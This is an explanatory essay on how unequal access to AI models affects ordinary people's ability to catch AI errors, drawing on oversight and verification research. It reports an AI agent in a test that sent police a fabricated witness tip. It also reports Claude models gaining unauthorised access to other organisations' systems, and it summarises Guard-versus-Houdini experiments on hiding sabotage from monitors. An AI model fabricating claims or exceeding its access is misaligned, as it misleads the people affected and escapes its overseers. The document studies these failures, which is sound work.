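# Unequal access to AI models and people's ability to oversee AI

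## How ordinary users come to oversee AI

Distributed oversight means that many separate users, affected people and organisations, rather than one central body, detect and correct AI errors and misuse. Developers, regulators and specialist testers also check AI systems, but they can't follow every conversation or read every document that a model writes. Much of the checking is therefore left to the people who receive the output, such as a patient who thinks a dose looks wrong or a shopkeeper who doesn't believe an email from his bank.

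These people do not all have the same AI tools. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and developers offer some of these only to selected organisations, or to nobody outside. Other people pay for a strong public model, use a free one, or run an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download. Many people use no AI at all. The capability gap between two parties is the difference in strength between the AI available to each. The party with the stronger AI is the better equipped party, and the other is the less equipped party. A wide gap might leave the less equipped party unable to do their share of the overseeing, depending on what overseeing involves in practice. A small incident from the summer of 2026 helps show what it involves.

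### The Philadelphia tip

At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, a Philadelphia police website that collects information on unsolved murders received a false tip from an AI model. The sender was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model made by the AI company Anthropic, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). "I recall seeing someone matching the description," the message read, and it placed the sighting near a street that appears on the case's page. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model worked as an agent, an AI system that takes actions for someone. The model had to think up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and then perform them. Its instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms.

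The tip went to spam, for reasons the police have not explained, and no homicide investigator saw it. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, seventy-two days later, and told the police on October 7. The department had not known about it until then. Officers then found the submission in the website's records, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic shut down the testing process and added a validation step for future tests, The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported, while the department called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

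Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases as having had "minimal real-world impact". That seems right for the tip, but a spam folder limited its impact, and no recipient had seen through it.

### Five steps, and where a stronger model helps

To correct an AI fault, a user or an affected person has to encounter the output, suspect it is wrong, check it, act on the result, and tell someone who can fix the cause. If one step fails, the later ones usually don't happen.

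In Philadelphia the process stopped because the investigators never saw the output. The spam folder protected them from the message, but it also kept them from wondering about it. A strong model on the police side could have read the spam and might have found the tip, but it could not have read messages that never reached the department. Many people affected by AI never receive the output at all. For example, a job applicant whose file a model has ranked low sees only a rejection letter.

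Suspecting that a machine wrote a message is a different step, and a stronger model can help a lot with it. The tip was short and polite, and nothing in its wording showed that a machine had written it. A stronger model can read every message with the same attention and flag the odd ones, which a tired officer doesn't do late at night. A weak model can do harm at this step if its user assumes that the messages it didn't flag are fine.

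If somebody had checked the tip, they would quickly have found a reason to doubt it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that the website contained no description of the perpetrator, although the tip mentioned a person "matching the description". This doesn't prove the tip false, since a real witness might have heard a description elsewhere. But an officer could have noticed the problem in a minute by reading the page, without any AI. Establishing whether somebody was really near that street on the night in question would take a camera recording or a second witness, and a model that reasons better can't make up for the lack of that evidence.

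Acting on the result takes authority and time. An officer can discard a tip and a customer can refuse to pay, but a tenant who can show that a landlord's screening software misread her record still needs someone obliged to hear her appeal. A good model will write her a better letter more quickly, but it can't give her legal standing.

People who spot an error also need to tell someone who can fix its cause. If an officer had spotted the false tip in July, he could not have known that Claude wrote it, because the record connecting the text to the model was in Anthropic's logs. The cause was a gap in a test's instructions, and the only people who could close it did not know it existed. In the end, it was the company that informed the police.

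Even the holder of the logs can have trouble finding things in them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers more serious events, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, which staff found in August while assembling material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, just under 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as bad or worse. Anthropic published that result on September 9 and discovered the Philadelphia tip nineteen days later. It rates the tip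 as much less severe, so the discovery doesn't contradict the published result, but it suggests how much can go unnoticed in records of that size. Reviewing 9.2 million transcripts is also close to impossible without a strong model, and outsiders could not have done it with any model because they had no access to the transcripts.

AI companies do sometimes respond to reports from outside. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* mentions an outside warning in April 2026 that led Anthropic to confirm a problem involving a few contractors at data-labelling vendors. The sender had something to report and a recipient who could act on it, and the strength of the sender's own AI probably mattered little.

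### Errors, manipulation and misuse

What people have to notice comes in three kinds, and they leave different traces.

An honest error is a wrong output produced without intent to deceive, such as an invented court citation or a miscalculated dose. Users can find these errors by checking the output against outside evidence or looking for inconsistencies in it.

Manipulation is an attempt to influence what someone believes or decides by exploiting a weakness instead of giving good reasons. It doesn't have to involve false statements, so checking facts may not reveal it. Another difficulty is that the person who has to notice the manipulation is the one being influenced by it.

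When someone misuses a model to harm another person, the victim often never learns that AI was involved. The victim sees the email or hears the voice on the telephone, but not the instructions that produced it. The developer may have the instructions but know nothing about the victim. Anthropic's *threat intelligence report september 2026* (2026) collects cases of people abusing Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. It attempts to measure "uplift", meaning how much more harm they did with AI than they would have done without it, in speed, scale and depth. A bank customer who receives one fraudulent message cannot see the scale of the fraud.

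The Philadelphia tip doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. To a detective, it would have looked like misuse by someone wasting police time. The Straits Times reported that the department objected to an AI system "presenting fabricated information as though it came from a person". Yet no person had wanted a false tip sent. Error is the closest fit, although it is a stretch to call inventing a witness an "honest" error. The category matters for the remedy, because police can warn or prosecute a hoaxer, whereas a badly designed test needs its designers to change it.

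### Terms from the research

Most of the relevant experiments come from research on scalable oversight, the methods by which people or weaker models supervise stronger models. If a system's work is better than anything its supervisor could produce, the supervisor needs a way to tell good work from bad without redoing it.

A checker is the person or model that decides whether an answer is right. Its error detection rate is the share of wrong answers it rejects. A checker that rejects everything scores 100%, so this rate means little without the share of right answers the checker accepts.

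A critic is a model that points out possible faults in an answer for someone else to weigh. Some of those faults may not be real. A judge is a person or model that reaches a verdict after hearing a critic, an adviser or a debate.

In a debate, two AI systems argue before a judge, normally for opposite answers. Researchers hope that a false claim is hard to defend against an able opponent with a strong incentive to expose it, so that the judge can follow a dispute they could not have settled alone. In consultancy, the judge hears a single AI adviser, which may be arguing for the wrong answer. Researchers mostly use consultancy as a comparison for debate, but it more closely resembles how people ask one chatbot a question and read its answer.

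### Are the less equipped blind?

The strongest version of the hypothesis that unequal access undermines distributed oversight is that people with worse access to AI can't see what people with better access are doing. Someone who can't follow a contract or a program can't tell whether it is sound or only looks sound. Because he doesn't suspect a problem, he doesn't seek help or complain, and outsiders can't tell his silence from satisfaction. The people who could see the fault are those with better access, and sometimes they profit from it.

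Political theory lends this some support. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that ordinary ideas of accountability assume roughly comparable minds in those who hold power and those subject to it. People can't contest an arbitrary decision unless they can recognise it as arbitrary, or trust an authority on its record unless they can judge that record. Rost also argues that when the disparity becomes radical, safeguards that normally work independently begin to fail together, because they all depend on the same capacity to oversee. However, he is writing about a superintelligent authority governing human beings, a far wider disparity than the one between two customers of different AI companies. He also considers central banks and constitutional courts, which the public holds to account despite a real but limited disadvantage in expertise. The gap between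 users looks more like the one between the public and a central bank, at least for now.

The main reply to the hypothesis has two parts. One is that checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Even a powerful computer may be unable to find the two large primes that multiply to a given number, but a pocket calculator is enough to multiply them and confirm the answer. The false tip could be checked in a similar way, by comparing it with the page it referred to. This holds for a lot of what people ask of AI, but not for everything. A one-sided but accurate sales pitch, for example, is hard to fault by any quick test.

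Warnings also spread, so not everyone has to catch a fault if one person does and the rest hear of it. If twenty people each have only a 10% chance of spotting a fraud, and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. That result depends heavily on independence, and twenty people who consult the same model may well miss the same thing. Warnings also can't spread without a channel for them, which the Philadelphia police did not have.

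### Two different gaps

Experiments offer something to both sides. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, turned oversight into games between a "Guard", which tries to catch something, and a "Houdini", which tries to get it past the Guard. They played many models against one another in both roles and rated them on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

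p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Equal ratings give 50%. A Guard that is 400 points behind wins one game in eleven.

In one game the Houdini hid a fault in a computer program and the Guard inspected the code. General ability raised the Houdini's rating faster than the Guard's, which supports the hypothesis. But even the strongest Houdinis did not do significantly better than 50% against the weakest Guards, and stronger Houdinis won more often because their sabotaged programs more often worked, not because the sabotage was harder to see. In Mafia, a party game in which villagers try to identify a hidden killer, general ability improved detection more than deception. The forecasts are worse for a wide gap in ability. For a gap of 400 points, with trusted models supervising stronger ones in stages, Engels and colleagues predicted that oversight would succeed 10.0% of the time in the code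 game and 13.5% in Mafia. They used models that are long out of date, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the general pattern of these results is more useful than the exact numbers.

Below some level of general ability, a model can't play a game at all, and above a higher level, further ability doesn't improve its play. In a simple counting game, models that had found the winning strategy did equally well regardless of their general ability. Similarly, a modest model could probably check a tip against a webpage as well as a frontier model could.

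What such experiments measure is the gap between an overseer and the system it oversees, often as a stand-in for the gap between humans and AI. The gap between two users is another quantity. Take a system rated 1200 at getting faults past checkers, and two users whose checkers rate 1200 and 1000. By the formula above they catch 50% and 24% of the faults, so it matters a good deal which of them is looking. Raise the system to 2000 and they catch about 1% and 0.3%. The difference between the users is still 200 points, but now both are nearly blind, and giving the poorer user the richer one's checker would hardly help. (The ratings are invented for illustration.)

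The two gaps coincide when the better equipped party uses a strong system against the other, as in a fraud or a negotiation. The experiments with weak judges and strong models apply fairly directly to these cases. When two users face the same outside system, such experiments can show how well each would do alone, but not whether one would warn the other.

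## Why users have models of different strength

Two people with the same doubtful document may differ in how capable a model they can use, how many copies of it they can run, and whether they have one at all. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) call these dimensions quality, quantity and availability in *Agentic Inequality*. They are writing about agents, but the same dimensions apply to checking documents.

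For an agent to be available to someone, a company has to offer it where they live and the law has to allow it. The person also has to be able to afford it and work out how to use it, in a language it handles well. An agent's quality includes how well it reasons and how much it knows (its "core intelligence"), its speed, reliability and temperament, and the outside tools and databases it can use. Sharp and colleagues expect core intelligence and tool use to matter most for inequality, and a person can have one without the other. For example, a mediocre model that can search the land registry will catch a seller who doesn't own the house, while a brilliant model without access to the registry may not.

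### Free and paid plans

The commonest difference is between people who pay and people who don't. At a press briefing on December 2, 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, put the chatbot's weekly users at about 1.2 billion and its paying subscribers at more than 100 million. That is roughly one in twelve, according to Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, who cites Business Insider. About 1.1 billion people therefore use the free version. (Some of them may pay for another company's model, so this isn't a count of people who have only free AI.)

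OpenAI's February figure of 50 million paying users covered only consumer plans, while the new figure, which is about twice as large, also includes business plans (Kowalski, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paid Plans*). According to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, OpenAI also had more than 9 million paying business users in February, and 900 million weekly users overall. If the categories match, the paying share of weekly users rose from about 6.6% to 8.3%.

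The eleven in twelve ChatGPT users who don't pay have had unlimited text chats with GPT-5.6 Luna and a "Think" button for deeper reasoning since August 10, according to Sina's *ChatGPT付费用户5000万多吗？* (2026). Luna is the version of GPT-5.6 that OpenAI built for speed and low cost. Terra is more powerful, and Sol is the most powerful, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Only Sol has the highest reasoning setting and an "ultra" mode that splits a job among several agents, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

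Developers who buy the models directly pay by the token, a fragment of a word. At its launch, Sol cost $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written. TechSpot's *OpenAI reaches one billion active users as it cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that an 80% price cut on July 30 brought Luna down to $0.20 and $1.20. That makes Sol 25 times as expensive, but the difference is trivial for a single document. A fifty-page contract might run to 30,000 tokens. Reading it would cost 15 cents with Sol and less than one cent with Luna, plus the cost of the reasoning and the answer. Price probably keeps few people in rich countries from having a strong model check one important contract. It matters more for routine checking, because most people will use whatever their free app offers.

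### How much AI a user can run

Spending also buys more AI use, and the gap between the extremes is much wider here. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, reports that the company's median researcher used more than $600 worth of coding agents a day in mid-August, valued at the prices outside developers pay, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth. Across the research organisation, agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. A November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), put the median at $2,400 a day. That is two doublings in about three months or less, which roughly fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

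OpenAI launched its ChatGPT Plus subscription in 2023 at $20 a month. Ten years of Plus at that price would cost $2,400, which one median day at OpenAI would pay for.

The comparison is somewhat unfair. A subscriber can often use more than $20 worth of computing at developers' prices, and OpenAI doesn't pay list price for its own models. Its researchers also mostly write code and run experiments rather than check contracts. Still, the figures show that one person can ask a question and read the answer, while another with the same model can have dozens of agents search for faults all day.

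Extra agents help more with checking when they differ from one another. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which several limited agents outperformed a single more advanced one, especially when they used different models, instructions or tools. Agents that are nearly alike produce overlapping results, so adding more of them soon achieves little. The same problem arises when twenty people all consult one model. A company gains more from having five different models examine each supplier's invoice than from running the same model five times.

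Reading large amounts of text is no longer very expensive, though. Reading ten thousand invoices of a thousand tokens each costs $2 with Luna and $50 with Sol, so a small firm can afford a first pass. Costs rise when agents have to follow up on what they find by running code or searching records for hours.

### Vetted access

Some models are not for sale to the general public. In April 2026, Anthropic shared Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities, only with selected partners, The Information reported. It later launched Fable for general use. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Fable has the same underlying capabilities as Mythos but more guardrails and safety filters.

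OpenAI also gives different cybersecurity users different access. Claw Times describes three levels for GPT-5.5: the ordinary model, a version with looser safeguards for people whose defensive work OpenAI has verified, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, for defenders of critical infrastructure. Versions of GPT-5.6 with looser safeguards went to organisations that the US government had approved.

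The resulting gap depends on the subject. A tenant who asks Fable to look for traps in a lease should be no worse off than one who asks Mythos, since the underlying ability is the same. But if the owner of a small web shop asks Fable to try breaking into her own login page, it may refuse because it can't easily tell her from an attacker. She may not know that a vetting programme exists, or may not qualify for it. The restriction also protects her by keeping the same help from attackers, but someone else, such as the company that supplies her software, has to do the checking that she can't.

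### The restrictions of June 2026

The US government also contributed to the gap in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models late on Friday, June 12 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Fable 5 had been open to the public for three days (Arab News, 2026, *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order*).

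According to Anthropic, the order applied to any foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States". The government did not publish the letter, but a US official confirmed that the department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The terms would have covered Anthropic's foreign employees and foreigners living in America, so the company cut off all customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying.

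Access came back in stages. Bove reported that in the last week of June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned to users worldwide on July 1. Mitchell (2026) confirms in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* that the American organisations got Mythos back first. For several days, a selected group had Anthropic's strongest model while the general public had neither Mythos nor Fable.

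A milder form of this happened with GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. The preview began on June 26 with around 20 companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026).

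Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* quotes a blog post in which OpenAI also objected to making the process permanent because it "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders" and foreign partners.

Neither restriction lasted long. Fable was unavailable for less than three weeks, and Luna was the default model in free ChatGPT by August 10, about six weeks after the preview began. Gaps this short would do little lasting damage to anyone's ability to check things. But Sharp and colleagues observe that people with few alternatives are likely to depend more heavily on their agents, which leaves them more exposed when a service stops. For example, someone who relies on Fable to understand official letters may have nothing else to use if it becomes unavailable,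 whereas a bank has other models and a fraud department.

### Models that stay inside the laboratories

The strongest models are those that AI companies use themselves and have not released. Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal models "far more powerful" than their public ones, according to sources quoted by Mills (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They told her that many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely, and that some think future ones should never be released.

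Public evidence shows some of what the internal models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs. These results establish that the models are extremely good at mathematics, but not how much better they would be at finding a misleading sentence in a prospectus.

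It is uncertain how long AI companies' staff have new models before the public does. OpenAI was running experiments with models of the Astra class by July 20, and its researchers' use of AI rose steeply late that month. The programmer Willison (2026) guessed on September 6 that this was when employees gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, staff had it only weeks before the public, but this is just one model.

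Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap to widen. Releasing a model takes work that using it internally doesn't: filters against misuse, an interface, arrangements with cloud providers, lawyers, and training in skills, such as slide design, that AI research doesn't need. This work slows a company racing to build the next model. Each release might also provoke a backlash from workers or the government. Patel argues that the revenue from selling today's model looks small compared with the reward for reaching superintelligence first. I think this last argument is the least certain as a forecast for next year, since both companies still depend on customers and investors.

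Outsiders can hardly measure the gap, because METR's regular measurements cover public models. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where they relied on redacted material, but readers can't check most of the reasons behind them.

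### Open-weight models and skill

The best open-weight models are some months behind the best public ones, but nobody can switch them off, which is a clear advantage for a less equipped party. An order like the one of June 12 would not have reached a copy already on someone's own computer. Sharp and colleagues argue that once the weights are free, computing power and engineering skill become the scarce inputs, and richer users have more of both. People can rent an open-weight model from a hosting company, but then they depend on a provider again.

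Even people with the same model on the same plan get different results, depending on what they ask. A tenant who asks "is this lease all right?" may get a reassuring summary, while one who asks for the exact wording of every clause that lets the landlord raise the rent can check the answer against the lease. Sharp and colleagues expect technical skill to matter less as people direct agents in ordinary language, though knowledge of the subject will still help.

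Practice seems to matter. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people on individual plans use ChatGPT more often and for a broader range of tasks over time. Newcomers may therefore lag behind for a while even with equal access. However, the data measure usage, and people who use ChatGPT more often and for more tasks are not necessarily better at noticing when it is wrong.

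### What a lag of some months amounts to

Several of these gaps are delays, in which the less equipped party gets roughly the same model later. METR's measurements can help convert a delay into a difference in ability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. The tasks are mostly in software. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

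If that trend holds, a model L months behind the leader has missed L/3.6 doublings. The leader's horizon is therefore longer by a factor of

2^(L/3.6).

This comes to about 1.8 for a lag of three months, 3.2 for six months and 10 for twelve months. If the leading model can handle tasks that take a person 24 hours, a model three months behind would manage tasks of about 13.5 hours, one six months behind about 7.5 hours, and one a year behind just under 2.5 hours.

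The calculation is fairly robust to errors in METR's data. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% change in either direction would put the twelve-month factor between about 8 and 13. The horizons themselves were much less certain, but an error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same amount doesn't change the ratio between them.

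A change of pace would matter more. If the doubling time fell from 3.6 months to 1.8, a three-month lag would mean a factor of 3.2 instead of 1.8, which is why Patel expects the same delay to hurt the public more as progress speeds up. Progress at Anthropic appears to have sped up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR put it at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. The 3.6-month doubling time presumably reflects some of that acceleration already, so applying the full speedup to it would count that part twice.

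A tenfold difference in time horizon also does not mean that one model is ten times better at catching mistakes, partly because equal factors are not equal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are factors of ten.

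Benchmarks may also exaggerate differences between models in everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on real research tasks at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the real ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. If benchmarks exaggerated every horizon by the same factor, the ratio between two models would not change. But Naam also found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the METR trend predicts. On that evidence, using a model that is six months behind would reduce a user's horizon in ordinary work by less than a factor of 3.2.

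The most serious difficulty is that time horizons measure doing a task, usually one with a checkable result, while overseeing is mostly judging what someone else has done. METR's newer tests included some judging, and models did worse at it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. Weighing an argument is close to what someone needs to do when a salesman or a chatbot is trying to persuade them. A model a year ahead at programming might be only slightly ahead at that, or further ahead than the formula suggests, and the time horizon doesn't show which. Time horizons also measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, but a fraudulent email can be hard to recognise even though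 it takes only a minute to read.

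## Why a stronger model's errors are harder to catch

A checker's performance depends partly on which model wrote the answer. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had fifteen models solve problems, then had each model check the solutions from all fifteen, including its own. The problems came from twelve benchmarks and covered mathematics (2,347 problems), college-level knowledge (1,196) and reasoning in ordinary language (901). Each problem had a known answer, which the checkers did not see. A checker read the problem and one model's solution, wrote out its reasoning, and then judged the solution correct or incorrect.

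Checkers caught fewer errors when stronger models wrote the answers. Qwen2.5-72B, a fairly large open-weight model, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly every checker showed the same pattern in all three subjects. Most checkers also accepted more than 70% of right answers, and close to 100% of those from the strongest models. These checkers therefore accepted almost all of a strong model's answers.

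Strong models fail mostly on hard problems, so their errors may be harder to catch because of the problems rather than the models. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by measuring error detection only on problems that every solution-writing model had got wrong at least once. They also found no consistent link between a problem's difficulty and how well checkers detected wrong answers. Difficulty did affect how well checkers recognized correct answers. A checker would often solve a hard problem itself, get it wrong, and then reject a correct solution that disagreed with its own. On the hard problems, 39.1% of wrongful rejections contained this kind of mistake.

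Zhou and colleagues attribute the fall in detection to the different kinds of mistakes that weak and strong models make. Weak models make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves halfway through a solution. When a strong model overlooks a case at the start, the rest of its solution is consistent with that mistake. Another model counted the surface errors in all the solutions and found that they were less frequent in those written by stronger models. The same difference could appear in a lease. A weak model might set the deposit at €900 on the first page and €1,100 on the fourth, which any tenant can spot. A stronger one might write €1,100 throughout and overlook a law that caps deposits at €900, an error that only a tenant who knows the law would notice.

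The 17% figure probably exaggerates the effect somewhat. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B belong to the same family of models, and *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models tend to favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning, which makes them worse at checking models from the same family. Benchmark answer keys also contain mistakes. When a strong model's answer differs from the key, the model is sometimes right, and a checker that correctly accepts the answer is then counted as missing an error. But wrong keys could explain the whole fall from 68% to 17% only if three quarters of Qwen3-32B's apparent errors were mistakes in the key, which is hard to believe.

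A better checker did not always help. Zhou and colleagues discarded the answers that a checker rejected and measured how much this raised the share of right answers. As checkers, they compared GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, a far smaller model. GPT-4o's advantage shrank on very easy problems, where even the small model recognised right answers, and on very hard ones, where neither checker helped much. It also shrank as the model writing the answers got stronger, because both checkers then missed most of the errors. When a strong model wrote the answers, checking raised the share of right answers by about ten percentage points at most.

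When a strong model wrote the solution, both checkers could barely detect errors, like the two users whose outside system had become too strong for either of them. On problems of medium difficulty, a stronger checker was still clearly useful, because checking accuracy rose almost linearly with the checker's own ability to solve problems.

### Newer models

All fifteen models are now old. Fourteen had open weights and between 2 and 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. But Zhou and colleagues also found the same pattern in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and in the larger Qwen3-235B.

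*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested what were then frontier models without relying on answer keys. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to 80 recent olympiad problems, and human experts spent more than 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in those solutions. Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest solver, with 4 fully correct solutions out of 72, and all three models caught its errors most easily. Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors were the hardest to catch, although GPT-5 got more solutions fully correct. A model's strength therefore affects how hard its errors are to catch, but doesn't fully determine it.

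Pandit and colleagues also compared 29 checkers and found that the weak ones failed by accepting nearly every step. Their reported averages imply that GPT-5 rejected about 79% of the wrong steps and GPT-4.1 only about 14%, while both accepted more than 90% of the right ones. A student who had only GPT-4.1 to check such a proof would have seen hardly any objections.

They also found that models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they wrote correctly, and took this as a sign that checkers may not need to be as powerful as authors. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a checker with no skill can match the author. If 60% of an author's steps are right, a checker that accepts every step judges 60% of them correctly, so a checker needs only a little skill to do better.

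*COMPOSITE-Stem* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models from 2026, using a panel of five AI judges to mark their answers to scientific tasks. GPT-5.4 (which scored 4.3%) and Grok 4.20 (5.7%) tended to give plainly wrong answers that all five judges rejected. Answers from Claude Opus 4.6 (21.4%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (18.6%) more often split the judges three to two. A split vote doesn't necessarily mean that some judges missed an error, since some of those answers may have been borderline. But for a user with only one of the judges, the verdict on such an answer would have depended on which judge they had.

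Other tests from 2026 compare checkers and not authors. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, gave ten models 888 university-level proofs that AI models had written and experts had marked. The researchers chose proofs that a checking model had been unsure about, so ordinary proofs should be easier to judge. Five of the results were:

| Checker | Invalid proofs rejected | Valid proofs accepted |
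|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 73.3% | 78.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (open-weight) | 70.6% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0% | 94.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b (open-weight) | 38.7% | 95.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 96.4% |

The open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote better proofs than any model except GPT-5.5, yet it caught no more errors than gpt-oss-120b, which wrote the worst proofs. On a smaller set of 91 proofs, models that wrote better proofs did tend to catch more errors, with a rank correlation of 0.78 (1 would mean that the two rankings agree exactly). But proof-writing skill had a correlation of only 0.21 with a score that also counts accepting valid proofs. GPT-5.5 in particular rejected many valid proofs over minor issues such as a conventional omission or unusual notation.

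A checker can also be right to reject an output but give the wrong reason. When Kong and colleagues counted a detection only if the checker's explanation matched the experts', GPT-5.5's detection rate fell from 73.3% to 55.1%. Anyone who takes the objection further will have a weak case if the fault they cite isn't there.

### Getting more out of a weak checker

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that less equipped people can keep up. The study compared four small open-weight models with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on olympiad proofs that people had graded. Each model's score was the average of the share of valid proofs it accepted and the share of flawed proofs it rejected, so random guessing would score 50%. Scores ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Almost all of the difference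 came from missed errors. The small models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than the frontier models did, but the two groups' rates of rejecting valid proofs differed by only 1.1 points.

Better instructions removed much of that weakness. Naik and colleagues had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, search for prompts that would lead gpt-oss-120b to the actual mistake in each of 140 flawed proofs. At least one of twelve prompts worked for all but three of the proofs. Small checkers often fill gaps in a proof without mentioning them, and one prompt used this habit to expose the gaps by telling the model to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

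Prompts tuned to find errors also reject many good proofs, so the researchers built a second set of prompts for ordinary use. With these, a proof passes if at least eight of twelve runs accept it. This method raised Qwen3.5-35B's score on one benchmark from 75.5% to 85.2%, above the frontier models' scores. Finding these prompts took a strong agent and a collection of graded proofs, but anyone can copy them. Users still need to know the prompts exist and pay for twelve runs instead of one.

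Variety seems to matter more than the number of runs. Pandit and colleagues let up to sixteen quick runs of gpt-oss-20b vote under one prompt and gained almost nothing, but giving the model more time to reason helped a great deal. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) explains this with a model in which each wrong answer has its own chance of slipping past a given checker. An answer whose chance is close to 100% will survive any number of repeats. If Zhou and colleagues are right, stronger models produce more answers of that kind.

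Training can help even more than prompting. Kong and colleagues trained Intern-S2-Preview, an open model with 35 billion parameters, on roughly 2,000 expert-marked proofs and about 1,200 repaired ones. They ran it eight times on each proof and accepted only proofs that passed every time. On 94 unseen proofs, its error detection rate rose from 51.6% to 85.0%, compared with 80.0% for GPT-5.5, and it also accepted more of the valid proofs. A specialised checker like this could serve people without a frontier model, at least for one kind of document, but someone would have to pay experts to mark the training examples.

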